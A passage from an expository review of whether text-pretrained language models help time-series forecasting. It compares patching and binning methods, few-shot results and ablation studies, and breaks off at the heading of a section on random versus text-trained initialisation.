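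Patches may overlap. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TIME-LLM*, give the number of patches as

P = ⌊(T − L) / S⌋ + 2,

where T is the length of the window, L the patch length and S the step from one patch to the next. With L = 16 and S = 8, a window of 512 gives 64 patches. The formula includes one extra patch from padding the end of the series, so patches of 32 without overlap would come to 17.

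The decoder is often the largest trained part. In the example it has 12,288 × 96 = 1,179,648 weights, about 175 times as many as the whole Illness dataset has numbers, and a 720-hour horizon would need 8.8 million. *One Fits All*'s method, which later papers call GPT4TS, follows these five steps. *PowerPM* (2024), a paper on forecasting for power systems, lists 24 million of the 105 million weights in its copy of GPT4TS as trainable. Freezing the backbone can therefore still leave millions of weights to train on scarce data, more than the argument for text pretraining might suggest.

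### One symbol per value

Binning works differently. It divides the range of possible values into intervals and gives each interval its own symbol, so that forecasting becomes next-token prediction over a fixed vocabulary. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ChatTime*, applied it to LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters. Their method first rescales each value x using only the known history:

x̃ = (x − min) / (max − min) − 0.5.

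The history then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. ChatTime divides the wider range from −1 to 1 into 10,000 bins, which leaves room for forecasts outside the historical range. It replaces each value with the centre of its bin, written to four decimals between marker characters, and adds every such string to the model's vocabulary as a new word. It also adds a word for missing values.

The clinic's four counts, 20, 24, 22 and 26, become −0.5, 0.1667, −0.1667 and 0.5 before binning. Each bin is 0.0002 wide, about a thousandth of a patient, so rounding does no harm. The limited range can do harm, because the top of the scale, 1, corresponds to 29 patients. The clinic had 30 in its sixth week, which ChatTime could not have forecast from this history.

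ChatTime uses seven tokens for four values, including the spaces between them, compared with 22 in the LLaMA digit format and 34 in the GPT-3 format. A window of 512 values would still take 1,023 tokens in ChatTime, far more than 16 patches.

Patching and binning also differ in what the model has to learn. An encoder for patches is a continuous function, so nearly equal patches get nearly equal vectors from the start. Bins are separate vocabulary entries, so the model must learn from data which ones are close in value, and the usual training loss for tokens doesn't help because it penalises near and far misses equally. But binning lets the model produce a whole distribution by assigning a probability to every bin, whereas a decoder that minimises squared error gives only a point forecast.

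ChatTime first learned to continue one million slices of time series from about 100 public datasets. It then trained on 100,000 examples, divided equally between text questions, plain forecasting, forecasting with written context, and questions about time series. Both stages used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trained matrices. At ChatTime's rank of 8, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, instead of 16.8 million.

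Even so, ChatTime has 350 million trainable weights, because the first stage also trains the input and output tables that link words to vectors. Each table stores 4,096 numbers for each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 words and the 10,001 new ones, so the two tables together hold about 344 million weights.

Binning does not require text-trained weights. Chronos, a time-series foundation model, also uses binning but was trained from scratch on time series. *Foundation Models for Time Series* (2025), a survey, notes that Chronos leaves the language-model architecture almost unchanged apart from the size of the vocabulary. Researchers can therefore run the same network on the same symbols with either text-trained or random starting weights.

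### Which weights stay frozen

GPT4TS uses the first six layers of GPT-2. Zhou and colleagues froze the attention layers and the feed-forward layers (which transform each token's vector separately), because these hold most of what the model learned from text. They trained the encoder, the decoder, the position embeddings (vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence) and the layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors between layers with two trained numbers per dimension, and has only about 20,000 weights in total.

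Freezing was meant to prevent overfitting and preserve what the model learned in pretraining. With 10% of the training data, the frozen version had an MSE of 0.590 on ETTh1, compared with 0.753 for a version that trained every weight. The MSEs were 0.397 and 0.447 on ETTh2, and 0.238 and 0.273 on Weather. These results support freezing when training data is scarce, but they do not show that text put anything useful into the frozen layers, because training fewer weights can reduce overfitting whatever their origin.

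### Aligning numbers with words

GPT4TS's encoder learns only from the forecast error, so its vectors need not resemble those of words. Other researchers thought that text-trained weights would work better on inputs closer to text, and called bringing the two together "alignment." Alignment before the backbone trains an encoder to map numbers into the space of word embeddings and leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. Alignment inside the backbone trains some of the backbone's weights together with the encoder and decoder, so that its internal vectors adapt too. Zhang and colleagues use "aligning" more broadly, for any method with a separate time-series encoder, including some that train vectors for medical signals to match those of the accompanying reports.

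Time-LLM aligns before the backbone, which is a frozen LLaMA-7B. It first condenses LLaMA's word embeddings into a much smaller set of prototypes, each a trained mixture of word vectors. Cross-attention, an operation that compares one set of vectors with another, then rewrites each patch as a weighted average of these prototypes:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V.

Q comes from the patches, K and V come from the prototypes, and d is the size of the vectors compared. The softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch scores 2, 1 and 0 against three prototypes, its new vector is 67% of the first, 24% of the second and 9% of the third.

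Jin and colleagues illustrate the idea with prototypes such as "short up" and "steady down". Training optimizes only forecast accuracy, so a prototype need not have a recognizable meaning. In their case study with 100 prototypes, the model used only a few to rewrite the patches, and the most relevant were associated with words that describe time series.

Time-LLM also puts a written prompt in front of the patches that describes the dataset, states the task and lists statistics of the input, including its minimum, maximum, median, trend and five strongest lags (the delays at which the series most resembles itself). Leaving out the prompt raised errors by more than 19% in few-shot tests, and leaving out the rewriting of patches raised them by more than 17%. Some of the prompt's value may have little to do with language, since ordinary code computes the lags, and they give the model direct information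 about seasonality.

In *CALF*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) argued that alignment at the input is not enough. They plotted the internal vectors of GPT4TS and Time-LLM near the output and found them far from the word embeddings. The plot is weak evidence, because projecting vectors into a plot distorts the distances between them and a good forecaster does not need vectors that resemble words.

CALF instead aligns inside the backbone, with two copies of a six-layer GPT-2. It does not use patches. Each variable's whole look-back window becomes one token, so 512 readings of demand would make a single vector. One copy, the time branch, processes these tokens. The other, the text branch, processes the same tokens rewritten as mixtures of 500 condensed word embeddings. Despite its name, the text branch receives no sentences. Its weights stay frozen, while the time branch trains LoRA additions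 and position embeddings under a loss with three terms:

L = L_forecast + λ₁ · L_feature + λ₂ · L_output.

The first term of CALF's training loss is the forecast error. L_feature measures how far apart the two branches' vectors are after each layer, giving later layers more weight, and L_output measures the difference between the branches' final outputs. After training, CALF discards the text branch and forecasts with the time branch alone.

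Adding the two alignment terms to the forecast error lowered the MSE only a little, from 0.446 to 0.432 (3%) on ETTh1 and from 0.263 to 0.250 (5%) on Weather.

### Predicting the next patch

GPT4TS and Time-LLM use the language model to summarise the whole input window, then forecast every future value at once. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued in *AutoTimes* that this discards next-token prediction, the ability most likely to transfer. AutoTimes keeps that ability by forecasting one segment at a time. Its encoder turns each segment of the series into a token, a frozen LLaMA-7B processes the tokens, and one small decoder converts each output vector into a forecast of the next segment. Training compares the forecast at every position with the segment that followed.

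In this design the decoder no longer grows with the window or the horizon. With segments of 96 values, the encoder and decoder have 96 × 4,096 weights each, or 786,432 in total, which matches the 0.79 million that Liu, Qin and colleagues report. That is about 0.01% of LLaMA-7B's weights, less than the paper's figure of 0.1%. Errors can still accumulate from step to step, but a 720-hour forecast takes only eight steps.

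AutoTimes also uses a little text. Before training, LLaMA converts a short sentence stating each segment's start and end times into a vector, which AutoTimes adds to the segment's token. Segments of different variables that cover the same period therefore get the same time vector.

Liu, Qin and colleagues trained one AutoTimes model per dataset and used it for all four horizons. It had the lowest MSE on four of five datasets, including Electricity (0.159, against 0.169 for PatchTST), but not on Weather (0.235 against 0.226). The test suits AutoTimes, because the competing models had to produce long forecasts by chaining 96-step ones, and most of their designers had trained a separate model for each horizon. Adding LoRA to the backbone lowered the error further in most tests, for example from 0.140 to 0.130 on Electricity at the 96-hour horizon, so the text-trained weights were not ideal for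 time series without adaptation. *InA-Probe* (2026), a more recent design of this kind, shows its forecasts beside those of AutoTimes.

| Method | What one token holds | Backbone | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4TS | a patch | GPT-2, 6 layers | encoder, decoder, position embeddings, layer normalisation |
| Time-LLM | a patch rewritten through word embeddings | LLaMA-7B | encoder, decoder |
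| CALF | one variable's whole window | GPT-2, 6 layers | encoder, decoder, position embeddings, LoRA |
| AutoTimes | a segment | LLaMA-7B | encoder, decoder |
| ChatTime | a single value | LLaMA-2-7B | vocabulary tables, LoRA |

### The few-shot claims

These methods became popular largely because of their results with little training data. Zhou and colleagues set the protocol for tests on 5% and 10% of the training data. They treated each variable as a separate series, ran every experiment three times and averaged the errors over the four usual horizons. On ETTh1, ETTh2 and Traffic, 5% of the data was too little to form training examples for the 720-step horizon, so they omitted those results.

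They cut only the training data and kept the full validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training. A forecaster with only a few weeks of data would not have a validation set that large.

The competing models included PatchTST, which also cuts series into patches but starts from random weights, and DLinear, one of the linear models of Zeng and colleagues. Jin and colleagues followed the same protocol and took most of the baseline scores from Zhou and colleagues. With 10% of the data, the reported MSEs were:

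| Dataset | Time-LLM | GPT4TS | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.556 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 0.691 |
| ETTh2 | 0.370 | 0.397 | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| ETTm1 | 0.404 | 0.464 | 0.501 | 0.411 |
| ETTm2 | 0.277 | 0.293 | 0.296 | 0.316 |
| Weather | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| Electricity | 0.175 | 0.176 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Traffic | 0.429 | 0.440 | 0.430 | 0.447 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.371 | 0.385 | 0.413 |

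GPT4TS's average error was 33% lower than that of TimesNet, a convolutional network, and 10% lower than DLinear's. (The paper reports 13.5% for DLinear, but its summary table misstates DLinear's scores on Weather and Traffic.) Its lead over PatchTST, the model most like it, was under 4%. With 5% of the data, the lead over PatchTST was about the same, but DLinear clearly beat GPT4TS on ETTm1, with an error of 0.400 against 0.472.

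Some of these leads are no larger than the variation between runs. On ETTm2 with 5% of the data, GPT4TS had an error of 0.308 and PatchTST 0.314, while the standard deviation of GPT4TS's error over three runs was between 0.003 and 0.013, depending on the horizon.

Pretraining on images also worked. Zhou and colleagues used BERT, another text model, and BEiT, a model trained on images, as backbones. On ETTh2 with 5% of the data, BERT scored 0.452 and BEiT 0.459, both worse than GPT-2's 0.400 and PatchTST's 0.439.

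Jin and colleagues reported larger gains for Time-LLM, with an average improvement of more than 20% over PatchTST, DLinear and TimesNet with 5% of the data. A copying error inflated the improvement over PatchTST. In their ETTh2 results, the baseline scores taken from Zhou and colleagues are one column out of place, so PatchTST is listed with DLinear's score of 0.827 instead of its own 0.439. Correcting the score reduces Time-LLM's lead over PatchTST from about 20% to about 10%.

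Their comparison on full training data has a similar fault. For the four ETT datasets, the scores listed under GPT4TS come from a version with no GPT-2 layers. Correcting them cuts Time-LLM's lead over GPT4TS on those datasets from 12–15% to 4–7%.

Jin and colleagues also trained models on one ETT dataset and tested them on another. Time-LLM beat PatchTST in all eight pairings, whereas GPT4TS lost to PatchTST in seven. However, the ETT datasets all come from the same kind of equipment, so these tests give little evidence about transfer to a new field.

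Liu, Guo and colleagues got different few-shot results when they ran their own comparison on the four ETT datasets with 10% of the data. GPT4TS and Time-LLM both had a higher MSE than PatchTST on all four. On ETTh2, for example, they scored 0.579 and 0.589, against 0.550 for PatchTST. CALF did best on three of the four, but only narrowly on two of them, with 0.644 against DLinear's 0.647 on ETTh1, and 0.419 on ETTh2 against 0.421 for TiDE, another model without text pretraining. In their main comparison, Liu, Guo and colleagues gave every model 96 past values, where Jin and colleagues had used 512, and ran Time-LLM with GPT-2 instead of LLaMA. Those choices may explain some of the difference, and they mean that the advantage with scarce data depended on the set-up.

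AutoTimes can use the target data without training on it. Liu, Qin and colleagues trained the model on series from M4, a forecasting competition, and tested it on series from an earlier competition, M3. Placing an older stretch of the target series before the look-back window cut the percentage error by 13.3%. The comparison model received only the look-back window, a third as much history, so some of the gain may come from the extra input.

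In zero-shot tests on eight datasets, ChatTime had an average MAE of 0.2515 and Chronos 0.2512, although ChatTime had trained on one billion time-series tokens and Chronos on 25 billion. Wang, Qi and colleagues describe this as 99.9% of the accuracy with 4% of the data. Pretraining on text may not fully explain why ChatTime needed less data. The researchers chose its million time-series training slices by clustering ten million and keeping one from each cluster, and slices picked at random gave worse forecasts. ChatTime is also about ten times the size of Chronos, and the paper doesn't test a version that started from random weights. GPT4TS, trained separately on each target dataset, was more accurate than both, with an average MAE of 0.2286.

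Almost all of these comparisons are between whole systems that differ in encoder, decoder, window length and size. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods by removing the language model and leaving the rest in place.

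## Does removing the language model make forecasts worse?

Removing the language model mostly does not make forecasts worse on the standard benchmarks. Tan and colleagues removed it from three forecasters and found that the remaining models did about as well, and often slightly better. A larger study in 2026 found that text-trained weights help a model that also trains on billions of time-series values, mainly when it forecasts series whose behaviour changes over time. Both findings can be true, but neither shows that text can replace time-series data.

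### Three ways to take a language model out

The three forecasters were GPT4TS, Time-LLM and CALF. Tan and colleagues ran each on the eight usual benchmark datasets and on five more: exchange rates, Covid-19 deaths, New York taxi rides, withdrawals from British cash machines (a dataset called NN5) and monthly US economic indicators.

They then ran three ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see what it contributed. The first removed the backbone and passed the encoder's vectors straight to the decoder. The second replaced the backbone with a single attention layer, and the third replaced it with a single transformer block, which adds a feed-forward layer to the attention. Both replacements started from random weights and were trained on the target data along with the encoder and decoder.

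Thirteen datasets and two error measures (MSE and MAE) give 26 comparisons for each method. The ablations had lower error in all 26 comparisons with Time-LLM, 22 with CALF and 19 with GPT4TS.

These counts make the language models look worse than they were, because the original counted as losing whenever the best of its three ablations beat it. If all four versions were equally good, the original would still lose by chance about three times in four, or 19.5 times in 26. GPT4TS lost 19 times, about what chance would produce. CALF and Time-LLM lost more often.

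A comparison with one ablation at a time is fairer. By MSE, GPT4TS and the version with no language model each won on six datasets and tied on one. CALF won on five and lost on eight, and Time-LLM won on four, lost on eight and tied on one. The MSEs for GPT4TS, where the language model did best, show how mixed the picture is:

| Dataset | With GPT-2 | No language model | One attention layer | One transformer block |
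|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.525 |
| Weather | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| Traffic | 0.420 | 0.439 | 0.415 | 0.409 |
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| Illness | 1.871 | 1.960 | 1.763 | 1.830 |
| Exchange rates | 0.357 | 0.323 | 0.350 | 0.387 |
| Cash withdrawals (NN5) | 0.438 | 0.385 | 0.390 | 0.386 |

GPT-2 never has the lowest error outright, but no single replacement is consistently better. The transformer block's error is 7% lower than GPT-2's on Electricity and 26% higher on ETTh1.

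Many of the gaps are too small to interpret. Tan and colleagues computed 95% bootstrap intervals, which estimate how far a score could move by chance. On NN5, Time-LLM had an MSE of 0.404 (interval 0.273 to 0.548) and its transformer-block version had 0.347 (0.234 to 0.474), so the intervals overlap heavily. The intervals clearly separate the models only on the big datasets. On Electricity at the 96-hour horizon, GPT4TS scored 0.141 and the transformer block 0.128, each with an interval about 0.001 wide.

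Another weakness in the evidence for Time-LLM's clear loss to the ablations is that the rerun did worse than the published results, with an MSE of 2.017 on Illness where Jin and colleagues had reported 1.435. The published scores would have beaten the best ablation on six of the eight benchmark datasets. But the published scores may be wrong, because a second group also failed to match them, as described below.

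### Random weights and shuffled inputs

Removing the backbone tests whether a forecaster needs one, but not whether it needs what the backbone learned from text. To test the latter, Tan and colleagues kept CALF's architecture and changed only the weights. They started the backbone from either text-trained or random weights, then either trained it further on the time series or froze it, and ran all four versions on the eight benchmark datasets. Of the 16 comparisons, the random backbone trained on the series had the lowest error in eight, the frozen text-trained backbone in five, ordinary CALF (text-trained, then trained further) in three, and the frozen random backbone in none.

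They concluded that text pretraining contributes very little. But with both backbones frozen, the text-trained one beat the random one in 14 of 16 comparisons, though never by more than about 3%, and lost only on Illness. Text pretraining had therefore made the weights slightly more useful. Training the random network on the target series made up the difference, and these datasets had enough data for that. The trained versions were not strictly matched, since the text-trained one adapted only through LoRA while the random one trained all its weights.

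Another test shuffled the look-back window, which should make a forecaster less accurate if it makes good use of order. On ETTh1, shuffling the whole window raised the errors of the three original methods by 50% to 62%, and those of the versions with no language model by 56% to 59%. Tan and colleagues saw no sign that language models add a special ability to handle sequences.

The results on Illness fit that conclusion less well, because shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and that of its three replacements by 73% to 77%. A rise in error also doesn't show which part of a model depends on order. The decoder gives every position in the window its own weights, so even a forecaster with nothing between encoder and decoder is sensitive to shuffling.

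### A tenth of the data

These results come from datasets with plenty of training examples, where pretraining on text should help least. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations for Time-LLM and CALF on seven datasets, using 10% of the training data.

Time-LLM performed about as well as the version without its language model, winning seven of 14 comparisons, losing six, and tying one. Its two large wins were on ETTh1 (MSE of 0.555 against 0.621) and ETTh2 (0.371 against 0.407), gains of about 10% in the setting where advocates of text pretraining expect them. But Tan and colleagues ran only the ablations themselves. They copied the Time-LLM scores in this test from the original paper, whose full-data scores they had been unable to match.

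CALF without its language model had lower error than the full version in 12 of 14 comparisons, though the difference was usually very small (0.642 against 0.649 on ETTh1). The difference was larger on Traffic and Electricity, where removing the language model cut the error by 9% and 7%. Those two datasets have the largest number of related series, so even a tenth of their history provides a lot of training data.

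The few-shot test did not include the Illness dataset or GPT4TS, whose designers made the original few-shot claim. The full-data results on Illness fill part of that gap, because the whole dataset is very small. For each of the three methods, at least one small replacement for the language model beat it on Illness, by 4% to 11%. The intervals are wide enough that no single win is conclusive, but the results don't support the idea that text pretraining makes up for a short history.

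### What the language model costs

Training Time-LLM on Weather at the shortest horizon took 3,003 minutes (about 50 hours), while its ablations took about two minutes each. GPT4TS took 152 minutes and its ablations 16 to 24, while CALF took 12 minutes and its ablations about two. When making forecasts, Time-LLM took 28.2 times as long as its ablations, GPT4TS 2.3 times and CALF 1.2 times.

Training time matters less when data are scarce, because models train quickly on short datasets. GPT4TS took just over seven minutes on ETTh1, so the argument against using it there is about accuracy.

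Tan and colleagues built a small forecaster called PAttn to find out where the accuracy came from. It normalises the window, cuts it into patches, applies one attention layer and ends in a linear decoder. On the ETT datasets, Illness and Weather, PAttn placed first or second 34 times, counting both error measures at every horizon, while GPT4TS, Time-LLM and CALF had 33 such placings combined. The comparison used the three methods' published scores, so the trouble with reproducing Time-LLM does not affect it. The result supports the rival explanation from the start of the report, that normalising and patching account for most of the accuracy.

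Tan and colleagues tested only evenly spaced series, and they still recommended language models for tasks that combine series with written information.

### Alignment in appearance only

*Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (Zheng, Yue and colleagues, 2024) runs similar ablations and then tries to explain the results. It adds a fourth method, S2IP-LLM, which splits a series into trend, season and remainder before passing it to GPT-2. It also adds two replacements for the pretrained model, a single linear layer and the original backbone with random weights.

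Across four methods and eight datasets, the text-trained backbone had a lower MSE than the randomly initialized one in 15 comparisons, a higher MSE in 16, and the same MSE in one. On Illness, the linear layer beat the language model in all four methods, by 4% to 15%. The group that ran these tests was also the second that could not reach Time-LLM's published accuracy, although it lacked the memory to train with batches as large as Jin and colleagues used.

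Their explanation concerns alignment. They argue that a language model can use what it knows only if the vectors for patches and for words have the same distribution, and express this as a bound:

|E[f(s)] − E[f(t)]| ≤ K · W₁(s, t).

Here s stands for word vectors, t for the vectors made from a series, and f for the network. K limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

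Zheng and colleagues plotted word vectors and patch vectors before and after GPT-2 and found that only the centres of the two sets had come together, which they call pseudo-alignment. For example, suppose word vectors sit at −5, 0 and 5 on a line and patch vectors at 9, 10 and 11. Subtracting 10 from every patch vector gives both sets a mean of 0, but two of the three patch vectors still don't match any word. Layer normalisation, which GPT4TS trains, makes a similar shift. The way the patch vectors were arranged relative to one another looked similar whether the backbone had text-trained or random weights, so the researchers inferred that the forecasts came from the structure of the series and not from language.

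The bound limits how far apart the network's average outputs for the two sets can be, but it does not connect that gap to forecast error. As evidence about forecasting, the plots are as weak as CALF's.

A statistical test in the same paper adds little. If a forecaster has used every pattern in a series, one error should not help predict the next, and the Durbin–Watson statistic,

D = Σ(e_t − e_(t−1))² / Σ e_t²,

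where e_t is the error at step t, should be close to 2. For GPT4TS on ETTh1 it was 0.321 with GPT-2, 0.338 with a linear layer and 0.333 with nothing. All three are so far below 2 that the differences between them hardly matter. Neighbouring errors in a long forecast also go together for the best possible forecaster, since one unforeseen cold spell throws off many hours in a row.

A year later, some of the same researchers proposed a mechanism for pseudo-alignment in *Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They attribute it to two things acting together. The first is the cone effect, in which vectors passing through a language model's layers crowd into a narrow cone, so that they all point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity of patch and word vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was between −0.1 and 0.1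 before GPT-2 and above 0.9 after it. The second is that patch vectors vary in few directions. A principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of points varies, needed 21 directions to describe patch vectors and 712 of a possible 768 to describe word vectors. Some of this difference is inevitable, because each patch started as only 16 numbers.

Their remedy, TimeSUP, mixes each patch vector with the word mixtures most relevant to it before passing it to the backbone. This raised the number of directions from 21 to 224 and lowered the MSE of GPT4TS from 0.433 to 0.412 on ETTh1 and from 2.209 to 1.885 on Illness. On Illness, however, the linear layer in the earlier paper had reached 1.901 without a language model.

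The same paper has a result that counts against pseudo-alignment as the cause of poor forecasts. Giving GPT-2's attention or normalisation layers random weights removed the pseudo-alignment and clearly separated the two sets of vectors, but it made forecasts on ETTh1 worse than those of the text-trained version. Pseudo-alignment therefore describes how these models treat patches, but nobody has shown that it limits their forecasts.

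### A reply with eight billion observations

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that the earlier ablations were too small to be informative. GPT4TS and CALF keep only the first six layers of GPT-2, and each model in those tests was trained on a single dataset, which an encoder and decoder can fit on their own. A language model should help when one forecasting model has to handle many kinds of data, including kinds it wasn't trained on.

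The study used 62 public datasets with more than eight billion observations, training on 55 and keeping seven for testing only. Those seven cover wind power, solar power, air quality, sap flow in plants (two datasets, CzenLan and ZafNoo), NASDAQ share data and road traffic. The study also tested on the unseen later parts of ten training datasets. The model used all of GPT-2's layers. Its input was a window of 512 values cut into 16 patches, plus a short written prompt that described the dataset and gave the window's minimum, maximum and median.

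The researchers built the model in two ways. One aligns patches with word embeddings before a frozen GPT-2, as Time-LLM does with LLaMA. The other trains GPT-2 together with the encoder and decoder. For each design they compared text-trained weights, random weights and no language model. Averaging their MSEs over datasets and horizons gives:

| Test | Text-trained | Random weights | No language model | Text-trained best on |
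|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar datasets, backbone frozen | 0.471 | 0.575 | 0.493 | 6 of 10 |
| 7 held-out datasets, backbone frozen | 0.524 | 0.820 | 0.761 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 familiar datasets, backbone trained | 0.491 | 0.543 | 0.577 | 7 of 10 |
| 7 held-out datasets, backbone trained | 0.548 | 0.609 | 0.694 | 5 of 7 |

Text-trained weights gave the best forecasts in 24 of 34 tests. They also did better under a stricter count than the one in Tan's study, in which each side uses its best design for each dataset. The two text-trained models then beat the four others on 12 of 17 datasets, even though the others had twice as many chances.

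The size of the gain is less certain than the count. Two datasets, wind and NASDAQ, produce most of the advantage on held-out data. Without them, the frozen text-trained model's lead over the version with no language model falls from 31% to 5%, and the trained model's lead over random weights falls from 10% to 1%. On wind, even the text-trained models had MSEs of 1.015 and 0.963, roughly the same as always forecasting the long-run average. NASDAQ has only 1,244 time steps, and at the longest horizon a window and its forecast take up 1,232 of them, which leaves room for just 13 overlapping test windows. The study includes no naive forecast for either dataset. It also used a single random seed, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown.

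### Changing series and a router

Qiu and colleagues also examined which datasets benefit from text-trained weights. With the backbone frozen, the version without a language model did better on four of the ten familiar datasets (ETTh1, ETTm1, Traffic and Electricity), by 2% to 7%. These four had the lowest scores on a measure of shifting, which is how far the distribution of a series moves over time. Text-trained weights did better on the other six, which all had high scores. The ETT data are the most convincing evidence for this pattern, since ETTh1 and ETTh2 have the same variables, length and sampling rate, but only ETTh2, which shifts more, benefited.

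The shifting score is crude. For each of a range of levels between a series' lowest and highest values, it finds the median time at which the series was above that level. It then rescales these times to run from 0 to 1 and takes their median. The rescaling discards how much the times differed between levels, so a slight drift and a large one can get the same score.

For a cleaner test, the researchers generated 100 synthetic series for each of several properties and varied one property at a time. The text-trained model gained a growing lead as shifting increased. When series jumped more often and less predictably between states, a trained backbone beat no backbone, even if its training had started from random weights. Changes in trend, seasonality, mean and scale made little difference to which model did best. Normalising each window already removes most changes in mean and scale, which may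 be why a language model didn't help with them.

To see where the model itself makes use of GPT-2, Qiu and colleagues added a router, a small network that sends each patch either through the language model or around it. The router gives the two paths scores z₁ and z₂, adds random noise g to each and takes the higher. Because a hard choice gives training no gradient to follow, the training signal passes through a smooth version instead:

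y_i = exp((z_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j) / τ).

With scores of 1 and 0 and no noise, the first path gets a weight of 73% when τ is 1 and almost 100% when τ is 0.1. Training lowers τ from 1 to 0.1, so the smooth version gradually approaches the hard choice.

When GPT-2 had frozen text-trained weights, the router sent 14% to 21% of patches through it on the four stable datasets, 59% to 73% on the six changeable ones and 65% to 84% on the held-out ones. With frozen random weights, the share on held-out data fell to 14% to 26%.

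This agrees with the error scores but is not independent evidence for them, because the router learned by reducing the same forecast error. Its choices were not always right. On ZafNoo, it sent 78% of patches through GPT-2, although the version with no language model had the lower error (0.512 against 0.547). A penalty during training also pulled the overall share of patches sent through GPT-2 towards 50%, so the exact percentages depend partly on a setting the researchers chose.

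### Which controls are fair?

A frozen random backbone is a weak baseline because it scrambles the patches in a fixed way that the encoder and decoder must learn to work around. Qiu and colleagues found that it had a higher MAE than no backbone on all 17 datasets. Text-trained weights had a lower MSE than frozen random ones on all 17, but that mainly shows that a useful network does better than a harmful one. The random backbone of Zheng and colleagues had the same disadvantage, since only its normalisation layers could train, so its tie with the text-trained backbone is stronger evidence against the language models than it first appears.

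The better control for pretraining is a randomly initialized backbone with all its weights trained. Compared with that control, text-trained weights in the 2026 study did better on 12 of 17 datasets, with gains from 3% on air quality to 27% on wind, and worse on the other five, by 2% to 9%. This is the study's best evidence that something learned from text helps with forecasting. The comparison still favors the text-trained weights in one way, because both networks followed the same training recipe, and a network that starts from random weights often needs a longer run or different settings.

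Testing whether a forecaster needs a language model requires comparing it with a small network trained on the same data. Qiu and colleagues removed the language model but did not try replacing it with one attention layer or one transformer block, the replacements that often did best in Tan's tests. The remaining encoder and decoder may be too small to learn 55 datasets at once. If so, a modest transformer could recover part of the lost accuracy without any training on text.

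Removing the language model also removes any benefit from the prompt, because no backbone is left to read it. Without the prompt, the frozen GPT-2 model's average MSE rose from 0.471 to 0.488 on familiar datasets, almost level with the 0.493 of the version with no language model. On held-out datasets it rose from 0.524 to 0.673, still below 0.761. Leaving out the prompt therefore eliminated about three quarters of the model's average gain over the version with no language model on familiar datasets, and more than 60% on held-out ones. As with Time-LLM's prompt, some of the benefit may come from the statistics it contains, since normalisation had removed the window's level and scale from the patches.

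If knowledge from text produced the gains, a better language model should produce larger ones. Qiu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with the much newer Qwen3, in 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions. Both versions did slightly worse than GPT-2 with a frozen backbone and slightly better with a trained one. No difference exceeded 5%, and the larger Qwen3 beat the smaller only when frozen. In Gruver and colleagues' prompting tests, by contrast, models that scored higher on knowledge and reasoning also forecast better. Removing half of the backbone's layers did raise the errors in Qiu and colleagues' tests, which gives some weight to the complaint about six-layer ablations.

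### Replacement or addition?

The two sets of results differ mainly in how much time-series data the models had. When a model is trained on a single benchmark dataset, text-trained weights add little or nothing, and on Illness, the smallest dataset, simple replacements for the language model do better. When a model is trained on eight billion observations, text-trained weights lower the error further on changeable and unfamiliar series. In these results, text-trained weights help more when time-series data are plentiful, which is the opposite of what one would expect if text made up for missing data.

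The held-out tests come closest to showing that text pretraining can replace time-series data. The model forecast wind or solar power without training on those datasets, and its text-trained weights helped. But it had already trained on 55 other datasets, some of them closely related to the held-out ones. For example, the held-out traffic dataset contains road occupancy rates from sensors, as does Traffic, one of the training datasets. Nobody has run this test on a dataset with no close relative in the training collection.

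The time-series training also helped by itself. Training on all the datasets together, instead of one at a time, lowered the error in more than 70% of the tests on familiar data. On held-out data, the frozen text-trained model beat three time-series foundation models (Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, all from 2024) on five of seven datasets. The version with no language model did so on three, so part of that lead came from the training collection and the design of the forecaster.

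The study therefore supports using text in addition to time-series data. To show that text can replace some of that data, researchers would have to measure effective data transfer by training both text-trained and randomly initialized networks on progressively smaller datasets. Qiu and colleagues found that errors fell steadily as the training data grew, but they don't report the same curve for randomly initialized networks.

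## Do text-trained weights give a better start than random ones?

A network that starts from text-trained weights usually learns to forecast faster than the same network started from random weights. Researchers disagree about whether it also ends up more accurate. In 2024, the teams that built the time-series foundation models Chronos and MOMENT found that random weights did as well or better by the end of training. In 2025, a group centred on Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, found that text-trained weights still did better at the end. Differences in training length and settings probably explain much of the disagreement.

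### One network, two starting points

The cleanest test is to train the same network twice on the same time series, once from text-trained weights and once from random weights, with no layers frozen. The text-trained network may only learn faster, or it may also finish with a lower error. A lower final error would mean that the network gained something from text that it did not learn from the time series alone.

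Most of these experiments use binning, and the new bins need starting vectors. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) gave their 4,096 bins the vectors of the first 4,096 entries in the language model's vocabulary. Neighbouring bins therefore began with the vectors of unrelated word pieces, so any head start must have come mainly from the deeper layers.

The usual loss for binning is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the bin containing the actual next value. The loss is 2.3 when p is 10% and 1.6 when p is 20%. Training loss is the average over the data the model learns from, and validation loss is the average over data held back from training.

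### Random weights finished ahead in 2024

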